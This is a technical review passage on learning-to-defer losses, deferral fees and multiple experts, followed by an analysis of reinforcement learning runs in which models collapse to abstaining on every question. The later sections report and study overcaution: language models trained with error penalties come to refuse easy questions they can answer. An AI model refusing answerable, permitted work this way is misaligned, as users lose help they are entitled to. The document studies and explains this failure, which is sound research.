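Bayes consistency assumes a model that can learn any pattern. A limited model has to compromise, and minimising a consistent loss can lead to a bad compromise. Suppose a simple classifier looks only for a bright spot on each scan. It can learn "a spot means cancer and no spot means no cancer", or the reverse. An old machine produces 70% of the scans, and on these a spot always means cancer and the radiologist is always right. A new machine produces the other 30%, on which a spot always means no cancer and the radiologist is right half the time. The deferral rule can tell which machine a scan came from, but the classifier can't. The system would be perfect if the classifier learned that a spot means no cancer and the deferral rule deferred every scan from the old machine and none from the new one.

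Minimising the cross-entropy loss gives a different policy. Because −log q(y) applies to every scan, including those the radiologist will decide, the classifier learns the majority pattern and predicts with 70% confidence that a spot means cancer. On scans from the old machine, deferral gets a share of 0.50 and the best label gets 0.35, so the system defers. On scans from the new machine, deferral gets 0.33 and the best label gets 0.47, so the system answers, and it is wrong every time. Its overall accuracy is 70%, whereas always deferring would give 85%. The one-versus-all loss produces the same policy.

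Mozannar and colleagues showed that this problem affects all the earlier consistent losses they examined. These losses lack realizable consistency, which means that minimising the loss over the policies a model can represent finds an error-free policy whenever one exists among them. To test for this property, they generated data with 30 features per case that a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule could together handle without error. Their exact search and a new loss both came close to zero error, but none of the earlier methods did, including the cross-entropy and one-versus-all losses.

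The new loss is

−2 log( q(y) + [expert is right] × q(defer) ).

When the expert is wrong, this loss depends only on the true label's share. When the expert is right, it depends only on the sum of the label's and deferral's shares, so the model can give everything to deferral and nothing to the label without penalty. In the example with two machines, the perfect policy can bring the loss as close to zero as we like.

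Mozannar and Sontag's earlier paper contains a hint of this solution. Their loss has a parameter, α, that can reduce the weight of the label term on cases the expert gets right. At α = 0, the classifier trains only on the expert's mistakes. In 200 simulated problems with linear models, this setting did 6.4 percentage points better on average than a method that trained separate models of the label and the expert's accuracy. It did about as well as a method that was given the correct split of cases between the classifier and the expert. At α = 1, the only setting for which the loss is Bayes-consistent, the advantage over separate models disappeared.

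The loss is inconsistent at α = 0, however. Suppose an expert is right 40% of the time whatever the true label is, and the most likely label has a probability of 0.6. The weight for deferral is then 0.40 and the weight for the label is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the solution that minimizes the loss defers to an expert who is worse than the classifier.

Realizable consistency also probably requires a non-convex loss. We can minimise a convex loss efficiently, so a convex loss with this guarantee would let us efficiently solve a problem that, given the hardness result, is probably intractable. The 2023 loss isn't convex in all the scores together, but gradient descent still reached zero training error in the linear tests.

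The new loss also gives the classifier little training on cases that the system confidently defers to an expert who is right. Unlike the mixture loss, it produces a full-strength gradient towards the true label whenever the expert is wrong, even if the system is almost certain to defer. Mozannar and colleagues note that the classifier may be poor on deferred cases, and they add an ordinary cross-entropy term to train it on every case. The added term helps when data are limited, but the resulting loss no longer has the realizable guarantee.

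### How close to the minimum is close enough?

Mozannar and colleagues could not determine whether their loss was also Bayes-consistent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is, as long as the only penalty for deferring is for the expert's errors. They place it in a family of losses that replace −log t, where t is a share or a sum of shares, with other decreasing functions of t. The version that uses 1 − t keeps both guarantees for more general penalties, such as a fee for deferring.

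| Loss | Bayes-consistent | Realizable-consistent | Convex in the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, with cross-entropy | No | Yes | No |
| Cross-entropy, with "defer" as a label | Yes | No | Yes |
| One-versus-all | Yes | No | Yes |
| Realizable loss of 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |

Both kinds of consistency describe only what happens at the minimum, or in the limit as training approaches it. The same paper also provides H-consistency bounds, which limit how bad the true loss can be when training stops short. (H is the hypothesis set, the set of functions that the model can represent.) For an unrestricted model and the logarithmic version, without its factor of 2, the bound is

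excess true loss ≤ √(2 × excess surrogate loss),

where "excess" means the distance above the minimum. If training ends 0.02 above the minimum, the system's error rate could be up to 20 percentage points higher than the best possible. To guarantee that it is within 2 points, training would have to get within 0.0002. For the 1 − t version, the bound is the excess surrogate loss multiplied by one more than the number of labels, so with ten labels an excess of 0.0002 allows at most 0.22 points. These are worst cases, and a typical run may do much better.

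For a limited model, the bound contains an extra term called the minimizability gap. This is the lowest average loss that any single model in the set can reach, minus the average from choosing the best model separately for each input. In the two-machine example, the gap for the cross-entropy loss is about 0.61, because no single classifier suits both machines. For the true loss, the gap is zero. Training can therefore reach the exact minimum of the surrogate and still produce a 30% error rate without violating the bound. So a loss can have an H-consistency bound without being realizable-consistent. In ordinary classification, this can't happen with losses of this kind, because the gap vanishes whenever an error-free classifier exists.

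These losses often produce systems with similar accuracy. Mao, Mohri and Zhong compared six of them on hate speech, predictions of criminal reoffending and CIFAR-10 images labelled by people. On each dataset, the systems' accuracies were within one percentage point of each other. Coverage varied much more. On hate speech, for instance, it ranged from 45% to 59%. If the classifier and the expert are about equally good on many cases, accuracy hardly depends on who decides them, so two policies with nearly the same accuracy can give the expert very different workloads.

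Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) later extended the guarantees in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, proving Bayes consistency, realizable consistency and H-consistency bounds for systems with several experts and, under some assumptions, for deferral rules added to an already trained classifier. Liu and colleagues call this the most general consistency analysis of learning to defer they know of.

### From the ideal solution to a trained policy

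Realizable consistency applies to limited models only if an error-free policy exists, which is rare on real data. Mozannar and colleagues also generated 1,000 noisy cases for which the best linear policy had an error rate of about 7.5%. Their exact search had an error rate of 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for the realizable loss and 21.4% for the cross-entropy loss, the best of the earlier methods. The exact search minimises the true loss on the training data, so the gap between 7.5% and 11.2% probably comes from having too few examples. The gap between 11.2% and 17.8% would then come from the realizable loss or its optimiser.

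Deferral rules may need especially large amounts of data when the expert is good. Mozannar and Sontag derive an upper limit on how much worse a policy learned from n examples can be than the best one available. One term in this limit depends on only half the expected number of examples that the expert gets wrong, which is 200 if a radiologist misreads 4% of 10,000 scans. This doesn't prove that learning must be this slow, but it makes sense because deferring can only hurt on cases that the expert gets wrong. Liu and colleagues saw a related pattern in a simulation, where the classifiers stopped improving early in training while the gate needed much more labelled data.

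Even with enough data, gradient descent may not find the minimum. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the mixture loss is realizable-consistent, so its minimum is an error-free policy whenever the model can represent one. Such a policy existed in the 2023 tests, but the mixture loss still failed. Mozannar and colleagues attribute its poor results to the difficulty of optimising it. Liu and colleagues likewise caution that their hinge loss can be harder to optimise than a logarithmic one.

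All of these guarantees also apply to a penalty for deferring that has already been chosen. If the training loss includes no such penalty, a perfectly trained model will defer every case in the earlier example with easy, medium and hard cases.

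## Why do classifiers trained with consistent losses still defer badly?

A model can take a deferral fee into account during training only if the loss includes the fee. The usual way of adding the fee to the cross-entropy loss that treats "defer" as one more label preserves Bayes consistency but makes the classifier much harder to train. *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) traced this problem to the weight that the fee puts on wrong labels.

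### How a fee puts weight on wrong labels

Without a fee, the ideal shares are proportional to the weights η_y for each label and a for deferral. With a fee c, the system should defer only if a − c is larger than every η_y. Subtracting c from deferral's weight would give the right comparison, but on cases that the expert gets wrong the weight would be negative, and the model could then lower its loss without limit by driving deferral's share to zero. The usual solution is to add c to the weight of every label instead. Label y gets η_y + c and deferral keeps a, which leads to the same decision. The loss for a case with true label y becomes

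−log q(y) − c × (sum of log q over all K labels) − [expert is right] × log q(defer),

and the weights add up to 1 + Kc + a.

The middle term rewards the model for giving some probability to every label, including the wrong ones, which is called label smoothing. Engineers often add a little label smoothing on purpose to keep a classifier from becoming overconfident, but here the amount grows with both the fee and the number of labels.

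Suppose there are 100 labels, the most likely one has a probability of 0.9, the expert is right 95% of the time and the fee is 0.1. The system should answer, since 0.9 is 0.05 more than 0.95 − 0.1. The weights are 1.0 for the best label, 0.95 for deferral and 10.0 for the other 99 labels together, which is about 84% of the total, compared with 5% if there were no fee. The network has to detect a difference of about 0.004 between the best label's share and deferral's to make the right choice. Without a fee, deferring would be better by the same 0.05, but the two shares would differ by 0.026.

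The gap between the best label and each wrong one also shrinks, from 0.46 to 0.075, so a network trained on limited data confuses them more easily. The loss remains consistent because the right option still has the largest ideal share.

Mozannar and Sontag's original formula is milder because it adds the fee to the labels only when the expert is wrong. When the expert is right, it lowers deferral's weight to 1 − c. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024) show in *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses* that its average weights are η_y + c(1 − a) for each label and (1 − c)a for deferral. In the example, the wrong labels get 25% of the weight. But if the expert can only guess among the 100 labels, the wrong labels get 91% under either formula, so the smoothing is strongest on the cases where the system most needs its own classifier.

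### What the fee does to a classifier

Narasimhan and colleagues trained a small image classifier that could defer to a larger one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. As they raised the penalty for deferring from 0 to 1, the small classifier's accuracy fell markedly even on its own training images, a sign of underfitting, and its probabilities became more evenly spread across the labels.

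They also tested experts that had trained on only some of the classes, such as the dog breeds in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The systems deferred less at higher fees, as they should, and their policies hadn't collapsed, since they still deferred some cases and not others. But at high fees they were much less accurate than an ordinary, properly trained classifier of the same design that never deferred.

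Liu and colleagues tested the milder formula on CIFAR-100. Their simulated expert was right 75% of the time on half of the classes and guessed on the rest. The average loss they report includes the fees, so the error rates in this table are that loss minus the fees. The "corrected" rows use a remedy explained below.

| Loss | Deferred, fee 0.1 | Deferred, fee 0.4 | Wrong decisions, fee 0.1 | Wrong decisions, fee 0.4 |
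|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 10.2% | 5.9% | 21.9% | 30.9% |
| Cross-entropy, corrected | 15.5% | 10.7% | 21.3% | 21.3% |
| One-versus-all | 12.8% | 22.3% | 24.6% | 40.6% |
| One-versus-all, corrected | 8.0% | 4.0% | 22.8% | 23.2% |

With the cross-entropy loss, the higher fee did discourage deferral, but the error rate rose by 9 percentage points. Deferring 4% fewer images can account for at most 4 of those points. The rest must come from worse decisions on the other images, and Liu and colleagues confirm that the classifier's own accuracy fell as the fee rose.

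With the one-versus-all loss, the higher fee made the system defer more, probably because it had damaged the classifier so much that the expert looked better on many images despite the fee. If so, the deferral rule was sound and the classifier was at fault. This effect isn't general. With a stronger expert, who was right 94% of the time on the same half of the classes, the one-versus-all system deferred between 23% and 34% of images with no clear trend, and the cross-entropy system again deferred less as the fee rose.

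The weights may explain why the one-versus-all loss did so badly. Its yes-or-no estimates don't have to add up to a fixed total, but in the version Liu and colleagues tested, the smoothing still divides them by 1 + Kc(1 − a). On an image where the expert guesses and the fee is 0.4, the ideal estimate for a label with a probability of 0.9 drops to about 0.03, and each wrong label's ideal estimate is about 0.01, so the network learns to rate all 100 labels as very unlikely.

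Raising the fee did much less damage on CIFAR-10, which has only ten labels. When the fee rose from 0.1 to 0.4, the one-versus-all system's average loss, including fees, rose from 0.113 to 0.137. On CIFAR-100, with the same 94% expert, it rose from 0.247 to 0.507. The formula predicts this difference, but CIFAR-10 is also an easier task, which could also explain some of it.

### Adding the fee to one label

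To decide whether to defer, the system only has to compare deferral with the best label, so adding the fee to the other 99 achieves nothing. Liu and colleagues' correction adds it to a single label. Since nobody knows the best label during training, the loss uses whichever label the model currently scores highest:

−log q(y) − c × [expert is wrong] × log q(top label) − (1 − c) × [expert is right] × log q(defer).

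The next table shows the effect on the example with 100 labels and a fee of 0.1.

| Loss | Weight on wrong labels, expert 95% right | Gap between answering and deferring, same expert | Weight on wrong labels, expert guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fee | 5% | 0.026 | 10% |
| Fee added on every case | 84% | 0.004 | 91% |
| Fee added where the expert errs | 25% | 0.021 | 91% |
| Fee added to the top label only | 5% | 0.027 | 9% |

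Liu and colleagues prove that the corrected loss is Bayes-consistent when they build it from cross-entropy, the one-versus-all loss or the asymmetric softmax loss. In the experiments, the corrected systems deferred less as the fee rose, and their error rates barely changed.

The proof covers only the minimum of the loss, but the formula also allows worse points where training could stop. Suppose the fee is 0.4, the expert guesses, and the two most likely labels have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. If the model ranks the second label first, that label's weight is about 0.7, which is enough to keep it ranked first. The experiments show no sign that this happens often. The correction also ties the model to one fee, and *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* notes that designers may have to train a new deferral rule for each fee they want to try.

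### Many experts and no fee

A similar problem arises without any fee if the system can choose among several experts. The standard extension of the cross-entropy loss adds a "defer" option for each expert, weighted by that expert's accuracy. The ideal share of label y is then η_y divided by one plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. If each expert is right 75% of the time, a label with a probability of 0.9 has an ideal share of 0.51 with one expert and 0.06 with 20.

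*When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ImageNet by adding simulated dog experts. Each expert specialised in five breeds that no other expert covered, and was right on 88% of photographs of those breeds (one caption says 85%). The experts were right on 75% of photographs of other dogs and guessed on everything else. Adding experts could only improve the best possible policy, but the trained systems got worse. As the number of experts grew from 4 to 20, the error rate rose from 42.7% to 48.0% with the cross-entropy loss and from 45.8% to 66.6% with the one-versus-all loss.

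Neither system came close to always deferring. With 20 experts, the cross-entropy system deferred 11.5% of photographs, which is about right because dogs make up 12% of ImageNet's classes. The one-versus-all system deferred 16.1%, so at least 4% of all photographs showed something other than a dog and went to an expert who could only guess. This system deferred too often, but most of the errors came from a poor classifier.

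*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) describes another effect of the cross-entropy loss. Each expert who gets a case right adds a term to that case's loss, so a case that six of eight experts get right counts seven times as much as in ordinary training, and such cases tend to be easy. In the ImageNet test, this would give dogs about a third of the total training weight with 4 experts and about two thirds with 20, leaving the classifier relatively little training on the other 880 classes.

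Neither explanation applies to the one-versus-all loss, which did worst. Without a fee, its ideal label estimates are the true probabilities, however many experts there are, and Montreuil and colleagues show that its gradients don't have the multiplying factor. But the experts' terms still train the network layers that the classifier uses, so the terms from 20 experts may keep those layers from learning what the classifier needs. Neither paper tests this directly.

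### Rewarding one expert per case

Liu and colleagues reward the highest-scoring expert among those who got the case right, a method they call PiCCE, for "pick the confident and correct expert". Training only the "defer" option of the expert that the model currently scores highest, as the one-stage correction suggests, would make the loss jump whenever the top score passes from an expert who is right on a case to one who is wrong, and gradient descent handles jumps badly. PiCCE's loss doesn't jump, because two experts who are both right contribute the same amount when their scores are equal. The labels' weights are now divided by one plus the chance that at least one expert is right, so the divisor is never more than 2.

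PiCCE is Bayes-consistent if adding the most accurate expert to any group of experts does more than adding any other expert to raise the chance that someone in the group is right. With 20 dog experts, PiCCE reduced the error rate from 48.0% to 41.3% for cross-entropy and from 66.6% to 42.3% for one-versus-all.

Liu and colleagues also used real annotators, who had sorted microscope images of collagen fibres into three categories. Here, adding experts did increase deferral. As the number of annotators rose from two to eight, the cross-entropy system's deferral rate rose from 39% to 56% and its error rate from 15.2% to 16.7%. With PiCCE, the deferral rate rose from 31% to 39%, but the error rate fell from 15.2% to 13.4%.

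Heavy deferral sometimes worked well. In a test on colon tissue images with eight experts, most of them simulated, the one-versus-all version of PiCCE deferred 80% of cases and had a 1.0% error rate. The ordinary one-versus-all loss deferred 87% and had a 2.5% error rate.

Montreuil and colleagues object that PiCCE penalises experts for being right. If two experts get a case right, only the one with the higher score is rewarded, and because the shares must add up to one, training pushes the other's score down. A small lead that arose by chance can therefore grow. In a synthetic test, PiCCE never chose a specialist on cases that both the specialist and a rival got right. Either expert would have been correct on those cases, so the test demonstrates the suppression but doesn't measure how much harm it does.

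### Separate estimates for labels and experts

Montreuil and colleagues' own loss, from April 2026, removes the competition between labels and experts. A softmax estimates the label probabilities, as in an ordinary classifier, and a separate sigmoid for each expert estimates the chance, u_j, that expert j is right. The loss is

−log p(y) + w × (sum over experts of the log loss of u_j),

where w sets how much each expert's estimate counts. The system defers to the expert with the highest estimate if it exceeds the highest label probability.

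Adding an expert no longer shrinks any label's ideal probability, and training pushes up the score of every expert who is right on a case, whatever the other experts predicted. With one expert and w = 1, this is the loss Narasimhan and colleagues used in the first step of a method that applies the fee only after training.

Montreuil and colleagues compared the losses on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts, the best of whom was right about 70% of the time on any image. The others were right only when the better ones were, so they added nothing. A classifier trained alone got about 91% right, so a good policy would defer only the few images on which the classifier was unsure. With 32 experts, the results were:

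| Loss | Deferred | System accuracy | Classifier's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 4.3% | 91.9% | 90.8% |
| Classifier trained alone | 0% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| One-versus-all | 20.2% | 88.0% | 84.4% |
| PiCCE with cross-entropy | 36.4% | 85.9% | 88.0% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 51.6% | 78.3% | 68.0% |
| Cross-entropy | 69.5% | 71.2% | 87.2% |
| Loss based on 1 − t | 100% | 70.3% | 10.5% |

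The cross-entropy system had the opposite problem from the one on ImageNet. Its classifier was still fairly good, but the system sent more than two thirds of the images to experts who were worse. With 8 experts, it had deferred 47%. PiCCE also deferred too often and would have been more accurate if it had never deferred.

The separate estimates protect the classifier, but they don't guarantee a good deferral rule. They did less well in a test on forest types, where the experts were five trained models. The system got 93.4% right, which was better than a classifier trained alone (92.9%) and better than systems trained with every other loss. But its own classifier got 94.1% right, so the system would have done better if it had kept the 29% of cases it deferred.

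The loss proposed by Montreuil and colleagues trains the classifier equally on every case, so it would fail in the earlier example with two scanning machines, just as the cross-entropy loss does. Montreuil and colleagues say they see no limitations specific to their loss.

### Where the policy collapsed completely

In most of these failures, the policy deferred too often or had poor accuracy, but it still made different choices on different inputs. The clear exception is the last row of the table. Its loss, from *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, is one minus the combined share of the true label and of every expert who is right. In Montreuil and colleagues' tests, policies trained with this loss came to defer every case on all three datasets, and on CIFAR-10 this happened within the first few passes through the data.

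This was a real collapse on CIFAR-10, since a mixed policy got 91.9% right and always deferring only 70.3%. The cost was much smaller on CIFAR-10 images with answers based on human annotators. With 20 annotators, always deferring got 94.8% right and the separate estimates 96.1%. The asymmetric softmax also nearly collapsed there, keeping only 0.2% of the images. (Each annotator had labelled only some of the images, and the researchers filled in the missing answers artificially.)

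The loss based on 1 − t has strong consistency guarantees, and always deferring does not minimise it. For a policy that puts all of its share on one option, this loss equals the error rate, so a classifier that is right 91% of the time would have a loss of 0.09, compared with 0.30 for always deferring. A better policy with a lower training loss therefore existed, which suggests that the optimiser failed to find it.

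Montreuil and colleagues blame vanishing gradients. Under this loss, the push towards the true label is proportional to the share the label already has. Early in training, the experts are right far more often than the classifier, so deferral quickly gains most of the share. Once the true label's share falls to 0.001, its push is at most a thousandth of full strength, even on cases that every expert gets wrong. With the logarithmic version, the push on those cases would be close to full strength. All the losses in this test used the same optimiser and learning rate, so different settings might have made this one work. Mao, Mohri and Zhong's own tests of related losses with a single expert produced mixed policies.

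## Why can reinforcement learning end with a model that abstains on everything?

The loss based on 1 − t pushed the model towards a right answer only in proportion to the share that answer already had. Policy gradient methods have the same weakness, because a model learns about answering only when it answers. The KL anchor, a penalty for drifting from the starting model, doesn't reliably correct this. Che and colleagues prove that the anchor can weaken along with the reward signal, so that a model ends up abstaining on everything, including questions it could have answered.

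### Why the anchor fades

Suppose that a model computes a score v for each question and answers with probability σ(v), where σ is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−v)). A score of 2 gives an 88% chance of answering, 0 gives 50% and −10 gives about 1 in 22,000. Under an error penalty λ, answering earns m = p − λ(1 − p) points on average, so the expected reward is σ(v) × m. Its slope with respect to v is

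σ′(v) × m, where σ′(v) = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)).

Training moves v in the correct direction, raising it when answering gains points and lowering it when answering loses them. But the size of the gradient depends on σ′(v), the factor that also made the mixture loss's gate hard to change. When the model rarely answers, σ′(v) is almost equal to the probability of answering. At v = −10, the gradient is about 5,500 times smaller than at v = 0.

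Researchers already knew that policy gradients fade in this way. What Che and colleagues add is the effect on the anchor. If the starting model's score was v₀ and the anchor has strength β, the slope of the KL penalty is

β × σ′(v) × (v − v₀).

The factor v − v₀ grows in magnitude as the model drifts further from v₀, which strengthens the pull back, but σ′(v) shrinks much faster than that factor grows. For a model that started at v₀ = 2, the pull at v = −10 is about 900 times weaker than at v = 0, although the model has drifted six times as far.

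The KL divergence averages over the new model's outputs, so it gives almost no weight to answers once the model has stopped producing them. The penalty for abstaining on everything is therefore fixed and fairly small. For a model that used to abstain 12% of the time, the divergence is log(1/0.12), or about 2.1, which gives a penalty of 0.02 points per question at β = 0.01. In a model that Che and colleagues fitted to public benchmark results, β would have to exceed 0.116 before this penalty outweighed the points gained by no longer answering. They give typical values of β as 0.001 to 0.05.

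An entropy bonus rewards a model for keeping its outputs varied, but its slope contains the same factor, so it fades too. A KL penalty averaged over the starting model's outputs would not fade, but the standard method doesn't use that version.

### How answerable questions get lost

A fading push wouldn't matter much if it always pointed the right way. Combining the two slopes gives

σ′(v) × [m − β(v − v₀)],

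and if each question had its own independent score, v would settle at v₀ + m/β. With λ = 4.5, the threshold for answering is about 0.82. A question with p = 0.9 gains 0.45 points per answer, so at β = 0.01 its score would settle 45 above where it started. A question with p = 0.2 loses 3.4 points per answer, and its score would settle 340 below. The model would end up following Chow's rule.

But a real model uses the same parameters for every question. Suppose v is the sum of a bias shared by all questions and a term that depends on how difficult the question looks to the model. If half the questions have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.2, and the model starts out about equally likely to answer both kinds, the average push on the bias is proportional to (0.45 − 3.4)/2, or −1.475. The bias falls, which makes the model less likely to answer even the easy questions.

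Training also strengthens the difficulty term, which could eventually separate the two kinds of question. But if the model estimates difficulty poorly at first, the bias falls before the difficulty term has grown enough to separate them. All of training then slows down because the model rarely samples an answer. Che and colleagues assume that the difficulty signal stays between 0 and 1, as a confidence score does, so its weight must become large to outweigh a very negative bias. They show that this weight grows at most logarithmically with training time.

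The model also loses the chance to get better at answering, much like the classifier that gets too little training signal under Madras and colleagues' mixture loss. In a simulation where the model could improve its answers, average accuracy had risen by only 0.005 by the time the collapse was complete. It would have had to rise by 0.27 to make answering everything worthwhile. Even the KL penalty can favour abstaining at this stage. If training has changed how the model words its answers, the model incurs a penalty for that change only when it answers.

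The collapse therefore depends on three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average, which means that average accuracy is below the threshold.
- The questions share a bounded readout, so that a push on one moves the others.
- Abstaining is an action that the model samples during training.

Removing any one of them prevents the collapse in the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse. In their simulations with the two kinds of question above, average accuracy was 0.55. At λ = 1, where the threshold is 0.5, training found the best policy. At λ = 4.5, after 10,000 training steps, a simulated model that always took its more likely option answered no questions. With the most informative difficulty signal that Che and colleagues tried, the best policy would have answered 46.9% of questions and earned 0.199 points per question.

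Many models may meet the condition on average accuracy even with mild penalties. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual knowledge, uses λ = 1. When it launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. Che and colleagues infer that training the others with this penalty would at first have pushed them towards abstaining. The inference assumes that each model abstains whenever its confidence is below a sharp cut-off, and it does not cover newer models.

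### Rising reward during the collapse

The speed of the collapse follows from the same factor. Let P be the small probability that the model answers, and D the average number of points an answer loses, 1.475 in the example. The bias falls at a rate of D × P, and since P shrinks in proportion to itself as the bias falls, P falls at a rate of D × P². The average loss per question, L = D × P, then falls at a rate of L². The solution is

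L = 1/(t + a constant),

where t is training time, measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The average reward is therefore about −0.01 at t = 100 and −0.001 at t = 1,000. Neither D nor β appears in the formula, so a harsher penalty or a somewhat stronger anchor barely changes the curve.

This derivation ignores the difficulty term. Che and colleagues include it and prove that L stays between a multiple of 1/(t log² t) and a multiple of 1/t until the model begins to recover. Their proof relies on conditions that one can check in training logs.

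The average reward rises throughout the collapse. Answering everything scores −1.475 and answering nothing scores 0, so abstaining on everything improves on the starting policy, although answering only the easy half would score 0.225. A reward curve that climbs towards zero and flattens just below it is therefore a warning sign, and plotting coverage would reveal the problem.

In this theory, the collapse is temporary. The difficulty term keeps growing slowly, and eventually the few answers the model still samples are mostly to easy questions. Answering then earns a positive reward on average and becomes more common. In the main simulation, the average reward rose above zero after about 11,500 steps. The model's most likely choice was still to abstain on every question until some point between 30,000 and 50,000 steps, so a deployed model that always makes its most likely choice would have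 kept abstaining long after the average training reward became positive.

### How GRPO changes the penalty

The analysis so far applies to policy gradient methods that use the raw reward or subtract an average reward from it. GRPO usually also divides by the spread of rewards within each group, which changes the penalty once answers are rare.

Suppose a group of eight outputs contains one answer and seven abstentions. If the answer is right, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the answer gets a score of (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about +2.65. If it is wrong and λ is 4.5, the average is −0.56 and the standard deviation is about 1.49, so the answer gets about −2.65. With λ = 100 it also gets about −2.65, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the penalty. Right and wrong answers therefore have equal weight, as if λ were 1, and the threshold for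 answering moves to one half.

At λ = 4.5, this affects questions that the model gets right between 50% and 82% of the time. Answering them loses points on average, but when answers are rare, GRPO pushes the model to answer more. When answers are common, the division changes only the size of the push, and GRPO correctly discourages answering. If each question had its own score, the model would end up answering these questions about once per group. The designer's choice of group size would set this rate, probably without the designer knowing, and the penalty would have little effect on it.

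Bottman and Oblomkov also calculate that dividing by the spread would move the threshold in their experiments, and they trained without this division. In groups with several answers among many abstentions, the division also speeds up the collapse, with the average loss shrinking like 1/t² instead of 1/t.

Subtracting the group average can also weaken learning from rare correct answers. *TIAR* (2026) considers giving a larger reward for abstaining on hard questions. This raises the group's average reward, so a rare correct answer exceeds the average by less and training reinforces it less. In the paper's test, a reward scheme of this kind lowered accuracy by 0.76% compared with a fixed reward of 0 for abstaining.

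An obvious response to groups that contain only abstentions is to discard them and sample again until the rewards differ, as a method called DAPO does. If the model answers with probability 0.001, about 99.2% of groups of eight contain no answer. But such groups contribute nothing to the reward part of the update anyway. Discarding them leaves the direction of the average update unchanged, and each update now requires about 125 times as many samples. Measured in samples, the model collapses at the same speed as before, and measured in updates, it collapses much faster. The anchor acts once per update, so it also becomes 125 times weaker relative to the number of samples. (DAPO as published leaves out the anchor altogether.)

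Che and colleagues confirmed these predictions by exact calculation and tested most of them on real questions. They trained a gate with four parameters, attached to a frozen language model, using answers they had graded in advance. When answers were rare, the push under GRPO was the same for penalties of 1, 4 and 9. Quadrupling the group size lowered the answer rate at which this effect began by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4. They couldn't test the argument about discarding groups because resampling used up its budget from the first step.

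### Collapse in language models

For the main experiment, Che and colleagues trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on short factual questions. Before training, the model was right only 15–35% of the time on 80% of the questions, and at least 90% of the time on the other 20%. With λ at 4.5, answering everything would lose points, but the easy 20% were well worth answering. The model's first token had to be one of two symbols, for "answer" or "refuse", so the researchers could read the exact probability of answering. They used a method that doesn't divide by the spread, which rules out GRPO's distortion as the cause.

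In all three runs, the model became much less likely to answer 500 easy questions that it hadn't trained on. Its median probability of answering a question fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000.

The model could still answer these questions. When the researchers forced it to answer each one 256 times, its average accuracy was 94–97% at every check. For more than 430 of the 500 questions in each run, they could be confident that accuracy had stayed above the threshold throughout. At 95% accuracy, an answer scores about 0.73 points on average, so a model that answered only the easy fifth would score about 0.15 points per question, compared with 0 for abstaining on everything.

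In a control run with the same questions and random numbers, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the KL penalty on them. The median probability of answering the easy questions then stayed at 1.000 at every check in all three repetitions, so the penalties for wrong answers to hard questions must have caused the model to stop answering easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient on a fixed set of questions was exactly zero, compared with 108 in the control. The part of the anchor's gradient that acts on the choice to answer was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the collapsed runs.

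The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model nearly five times larger, in a single run. It refused more often from the start, answering only about half of the easy questions when it had the option to refuse. It collapsed by step 10 and answered about one easy question in 10,000 for roughly 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943, as the theory allows. By the end, the median probability of answering an easy question was 1.0, but the average was 0.65, so it was still refusing many of them. In the control run, the model answered 93% of these questions by step 10 and soon answered all of them.

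The experiment shows that the mechanism can occur in a real language model, but not how often it does in practice. Che and colleagues built the mixture of questions to satisfy the condition on average accuracy, and both models are small and belong to the same family. The models had to decide whether to answer before writing anything, so they couldn't attempt a question and then abandon it. The proofs don't fully cover a standard language model, because it uses the same parameters to decide whether to answer and to write the answer.

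### Mazes, mathematics and Minesweeper

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, reached a similar diagnosis without assuming a separate gate. They assign a reward of 1 to success, 0 to an error and f to a safe fallback. They prove that if a model chooses its outputs by softmax and the gradients of its scores are bounded, the policy gradient is at most proportional to the probability of the outcomes other than the dominant one. The gradient therefore shrinks toward zero as the model comes to choose the fallback every time, and the same happens if it comes to make an error every time.

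They tested this in SafeMaze, a maze on a 15 × 15 grid. A small network, with some prior training on both routes, could either look for a goal or walk down a clear passage to a safe square. Hitting a wall or running out of time counted as an error. The goal was always reachable within the limit of 50 steps. They trained the network with RLOO, the method that Che and colleagues used for their language models, and varied the reward for reaching the safe square:

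| Fallback reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | The network almost never used the safe square and made many errors |
| 0.2 | It sometimes reached the goal but soon stopped improving, and mostly used the safe square |
| 0.3 or more | It quickly came to use the safe square every time |

GRPO also collapsed within a few steps with a fallback reward of 0.4. Entropy bonuses of various sizes didn't help. Every run stopped reaching the goal, and the largest bonus under RLOO produced a network that always made errors.

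The same thing happened with language models. At a fallback reward of 0.4, Qwen3-1.7B learned to abstain on every mathematics problem in its training set. With a different training objective, it solved 21% and abstained on 58%, which gives an average of about 0.44 points per problem under the stated reward, only slightly more than the 0.40 for always abstaining. The difference was much larger in Minesweeper, where the fallback was to avoid mines without finishing the board, for a reward of 0.5. Qwen3-4B collapsed to the fallback under RLOO and scored 0.50. With the other objective, it won 77.4% of games, hit a mine in 6.0%, and scored about 0.86.

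These results extend the evidence to tasks where a model can reason or act before it abstains. But they don't test the claim about the anchor, because the settings listed for the mathematics experiments turn off the KL penalty.

### Average accuracy and the reward for abstaining

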